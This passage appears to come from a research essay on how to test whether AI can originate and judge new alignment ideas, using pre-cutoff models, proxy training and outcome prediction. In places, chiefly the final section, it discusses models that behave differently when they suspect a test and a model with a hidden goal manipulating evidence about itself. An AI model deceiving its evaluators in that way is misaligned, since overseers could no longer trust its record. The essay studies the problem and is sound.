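Another thousand gradable problems of the same kind would make the 95% more precise but wouldn't change the 50%. The jump from level 1 to level 2 is evidence about the 50%, as long as the next jump is similar. It may well be similar in physics. But in alignment, the harder questions are often ones that experiments can't settle, so success on questions they can settle is a less reliable guide.

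### Training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the developer's side. They distinguish the "true task", which people want an agent to do, from a "training proxy", a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

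The proxy is sensible, because an agent that predicts those results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But it learns only how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure something other than honesty, such as how well a model guesses what testers want to hear, the agent could predict the results perfectly and still design bad experiments.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make Einstein-like breakthroughs, describes a physics experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obey Newton's laws. They hoped it would work out the law of gravitation. The model learned something, but it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong.

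Mullainathan's team could see this because they knew the right law. In the honesty experiments, developers can't find out whether the proxy works without grading the agent on the true task, and they are using a proxy because they can't grade that task. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about how skills transfer to predict the result without grading it, or they could get better at grading the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight methods.

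### Would broad practice be enough?

Some people expect skill on checkable tasks to transfer to tasks nobody can check. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks reinforcement learning on an ever broader set of mostly checkable tasks will produce this transfer. Models already write well, for example, even though no computer can grade an essay the way it can grade a program.

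Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, so developers could train models directly on human ratings of it. Models' skill at writing is therefore poor evidence of transfer from checkable tasks, and the same training wouldn't work where people's ratings are systematically wrong.

This is a good answer about writing, but it doesn't show that broad training fails to transfer. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen as models have become generally more capable, as we would expect if Amodei is right, though they could have risen for other reasons. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one only on tasks a computer can grade and the other on those tasks plus human ratings, and have experts compare their arguments.

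Anthropic hopes instead that better methods of weak-to-strong supervision could train models for fuzzy tasks even though their human teachers make mistakes. Its agents did very well at weak-to-strong supervision in April. This would work only if the stronger model already has the skill, which may not be true for an idea with no precedent.

It also assumes that the student won't learn the teacher's mistakes. The student has no pattern to copy if the teacher wrongly rejects 20% of good arguments at random, but it can easily learn to reject every argument that uses an unfamiliar concept if the teacher does so. Developers couldn't calculate PGR on a fuzzy alignment task because it has no agreed correct labels, so they would have to choose the method using other tasks and trust that it transfers.

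### Finding an answer key

To test any of these hopes, researchers need tasks that are hard to judge in the relevant way but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of such tasks.

One way to test this is with work that experts can grade and non-experts can't. For instance, developers could train a model on biology arguments using ratings from people with no biology training, then have biologists grade the results. If the model had learned to exploit the untrained raters' mistakes, the biologists would notice. But they would miss any mistakes that biologists themselves share, and those mistakes matter most for an idea that has no experts yet.

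The other source is research that people finished after the model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a completed project and see how well it continues, compared with people. They could also test which of several training proxies best prepares a model for such projects. Older and weaker models are useful for this because more research has appeared since their cutoffs.

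*InquiTree* (2026) compares agents' performance on a pool of 30 papers from before and after their training cutoffs. The agents did worse on the later papers. This may be partly because those papers were harder, but the models may also remember results from the earlier ones. A record of success on published questions could therefore make a model look like a better researcher than it is.

Models sometimes correctly predict results from after their training cutoff. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer in a test set that postdated the model's cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data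 appeared only once.

But Uzunoglu and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that such a model must produce falsehoods in proportion to its discoveries. If the existing data gives the model's new proposals an average probability *γ* of being true, then:

expected discoveries ÷ expected falsehoods = *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*)

When *γ* is 0.5, there is one falsehood for each discovery. When it is 0.1, as it might be for more ambitious ideas, there are nine. Laboratories can test formulas and discard the nine bad ones. But even with a good record of discovery, people would still have to work out which one in ten alignment concepts to believe.

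### Models that stop at a past date

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has raised a more ambitious version of the test by asking whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

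Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to this with a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of experiments that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, and the thought experiment about a lift that later helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model mostly failed. According to 张, it usually imitated the language of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop the suggestion.

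This counts only slightly against AI. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model learned from about 22 billion tokens of text, very little by modern standards. Hla also gave this version extra training on experiments that contradicted its physics. That is a large hint, because somebody in 1899 wouldn't have known which of the many unexplained results would matter.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They suggested testing whether it could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but they haven't yet reported results. They did find that models trained on pre-1931 text could occasionally write a correct Python program after seeing a few examples. All the successes were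 one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

When a model is trained on old text, both its failures and its successes are hard to interpret. Computers had to transcribe the text from paper, and Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. So a model may fail because of transcription errors. It may also succeed because later material got into its training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, can give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

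### A test for an alignment concept

These problems would be smaller for a recent alignment concept, because text from the past few decades is plentiful and mostly digital. None of the published work cited here includes such a test. It might work like this for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check.

Christiano and colleagues published the problem in December 2021, but Christiano had discussed related ideas earlier that year, so the model's text should stop at the end of 2020. Researchers would train it from scratch, including on the alignment research of the time, and give it up to three prompts:

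1. What is the most important unsolved problem in supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors? State it precisely.
2. Suppose people train the system on questions whose answers they can check, and want honest answers to the rest. What could go wrong even if it does perfectly in training?
3. Here is a conversation in which the system reassures its users although it has evidence, which they lack, that something is wrong. What problem does this illustrate?

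An answer to the first prompt would be the most impressive, and one that came only after the third would show little originality. To count as a rediscovery, the answer would have to distinguish a system that reports what it knows from one that predicts what a person would conclude, and explain why checkable questions can't separate the two. The model would also have to use the distinction to find a flaw in some plan for honest AI published before 2021. Without that requirement, graders who know the concept might read it into a vague phrase, as one could with the "independent pulses".

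The graders would work blind, and some of the answers would come from people in neighbouring fields who had never heard of the concept. The graders should give separate credit for a different idea that is just as good.

The same experiment could test judgement by having the model write 100 answers and choose the five it considers best. If two of the 100 were rediscoveries, a random choice of five would include at least one of them about 10% of the time. A model that regularly did much better would be able to recognise the idea as well as produce it. Researchers should repeat the experiment for perhaps ten concepts. They should also have the model judge some ideas from the period that seemed promising but led nowhere, because otherwise a model that praised every bold idea would appear to have good judgement.

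Several precautions against leakage already exist:

- *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of models with a separate one for each year from 2013 to 2025. Its developers date each document by the latest time anyone could have written the text, and even build a new tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens) for each year. For alignment, this would mean dating forum posts by their last edit.
- For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), researchers asked about 2,344 dated events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak, though wrong ones mean something only if the model can recall earlier events.
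- For *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers gave five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what was in them. The models showed no reliable recall, but the researchers note that this doesn't prove they were unaware of every paper.

Leakage can also occur during the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after its training. To avoid this, a model from 2020 would need teachers from 2020 or tasks that a computer can grade.

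When a test question has a known answer, the person writing the prompts also knows it and can reveal part of it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates famous discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, to test whether models can derive solutions they may have memorised. This makes recall harder, but a well-chosen restatement can contain much of the discovery. Comparing the model with people given the same prompts would show how much the prompts reveal.

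Success would be strong evidence that AI can produce a new alignment concept, but weaker evidence that people should trust the next one it produces, because the graders would already know that eliciting latent knowledge was a good idea.

### Predicting which experiment will work

Researchers have more evidence on a narrower judgement, predicting whether a method will work before anyone tries it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. At least one method in each pair appeared after the models' training cutoff. They built their own system by training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it look up older papers.

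| Test | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods from published papers | 1,585 | 77% | GPT-4.1 without the training: 52% |
| Harder pairs in language processing | 45 | 64.4% | Majority vote of five experts: 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | Guessing: 50% |

The first result is solid. The comparison with experts and the test on unpublished pairs are less certain because they rest on so few pairs. The system answered 29 correctly and the experts 22, and random guessing would get at least 21 of the 33 unpublished pairs right about 8% of the time. Still, the experts did no better than chance, even though they knew their subject.

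Wen and colleagues didn't sort the results by how surprising they were. Their closest test was a set of 289 checks on features that might help predict the winner, such as greater complexity or specialisation. On average, the system's accuracy was 81.3% when the winning method had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. For one feature, a focus on new conceptual frameworks, the system was right 81.6% of the time when the more conceptual method won, but only 61.2% when it lost. So the system still beat guessing when a feature suggested the wrong winner, but it seems to have given too much weight to conceptual novelty.

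The untrained models' results are relevant to Amodei's view. OpenAI's o3, which had a great deal of practice on checkable problems, did little better than 50% even with the same papers to read. (The scoring was strict, since a model got no credit if it changed its answer when the order of the two methods was reversed.) The skill came from training on the task itself. Those models are old now, but *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained for the task matched or beat leading general ones. Both studies had thousands of known outcomes to train on, and conceptual alignment research has no comparable set.

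Anyone using Wen and colleagues' system would also have to rely on its record alone. Training on outcomes produced 77% accuracy, but training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first produced about 48%, so the successful version gives a verdict without an argument. That is acceptable for choosing which experiment to run first, because the experiment will soon show whether the verdict was right, but it would be a poor basis for accepting a new definition of honesty. The record doesn't cover such definitions either, because Wen and colleagues removed papers that weren't mainly about experimental results.

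### Records made under test

Even a model with a good record may behave differently outside the test. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, a problem the UK's AI Security Institute discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model that suspects a test may take more care or look for the answer the testers seem to want, even if it has no hidden goal. Carlsmith warns that a model with a hidden goal could deliberately manipulate the evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

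Questions with known answers may be especially easy for a model to recognise as tests, because they are tidier than real research problems and someone has already decided what information is relevant. Developers could instead record a model's judgements during ordinary work, without saying which ones they will grade, and score them once later research has settled the questions. The record would be more realistic, but it would cover only questions that do get settled. It would also take months or years to build up, and by then the developers would probably be using a different model.
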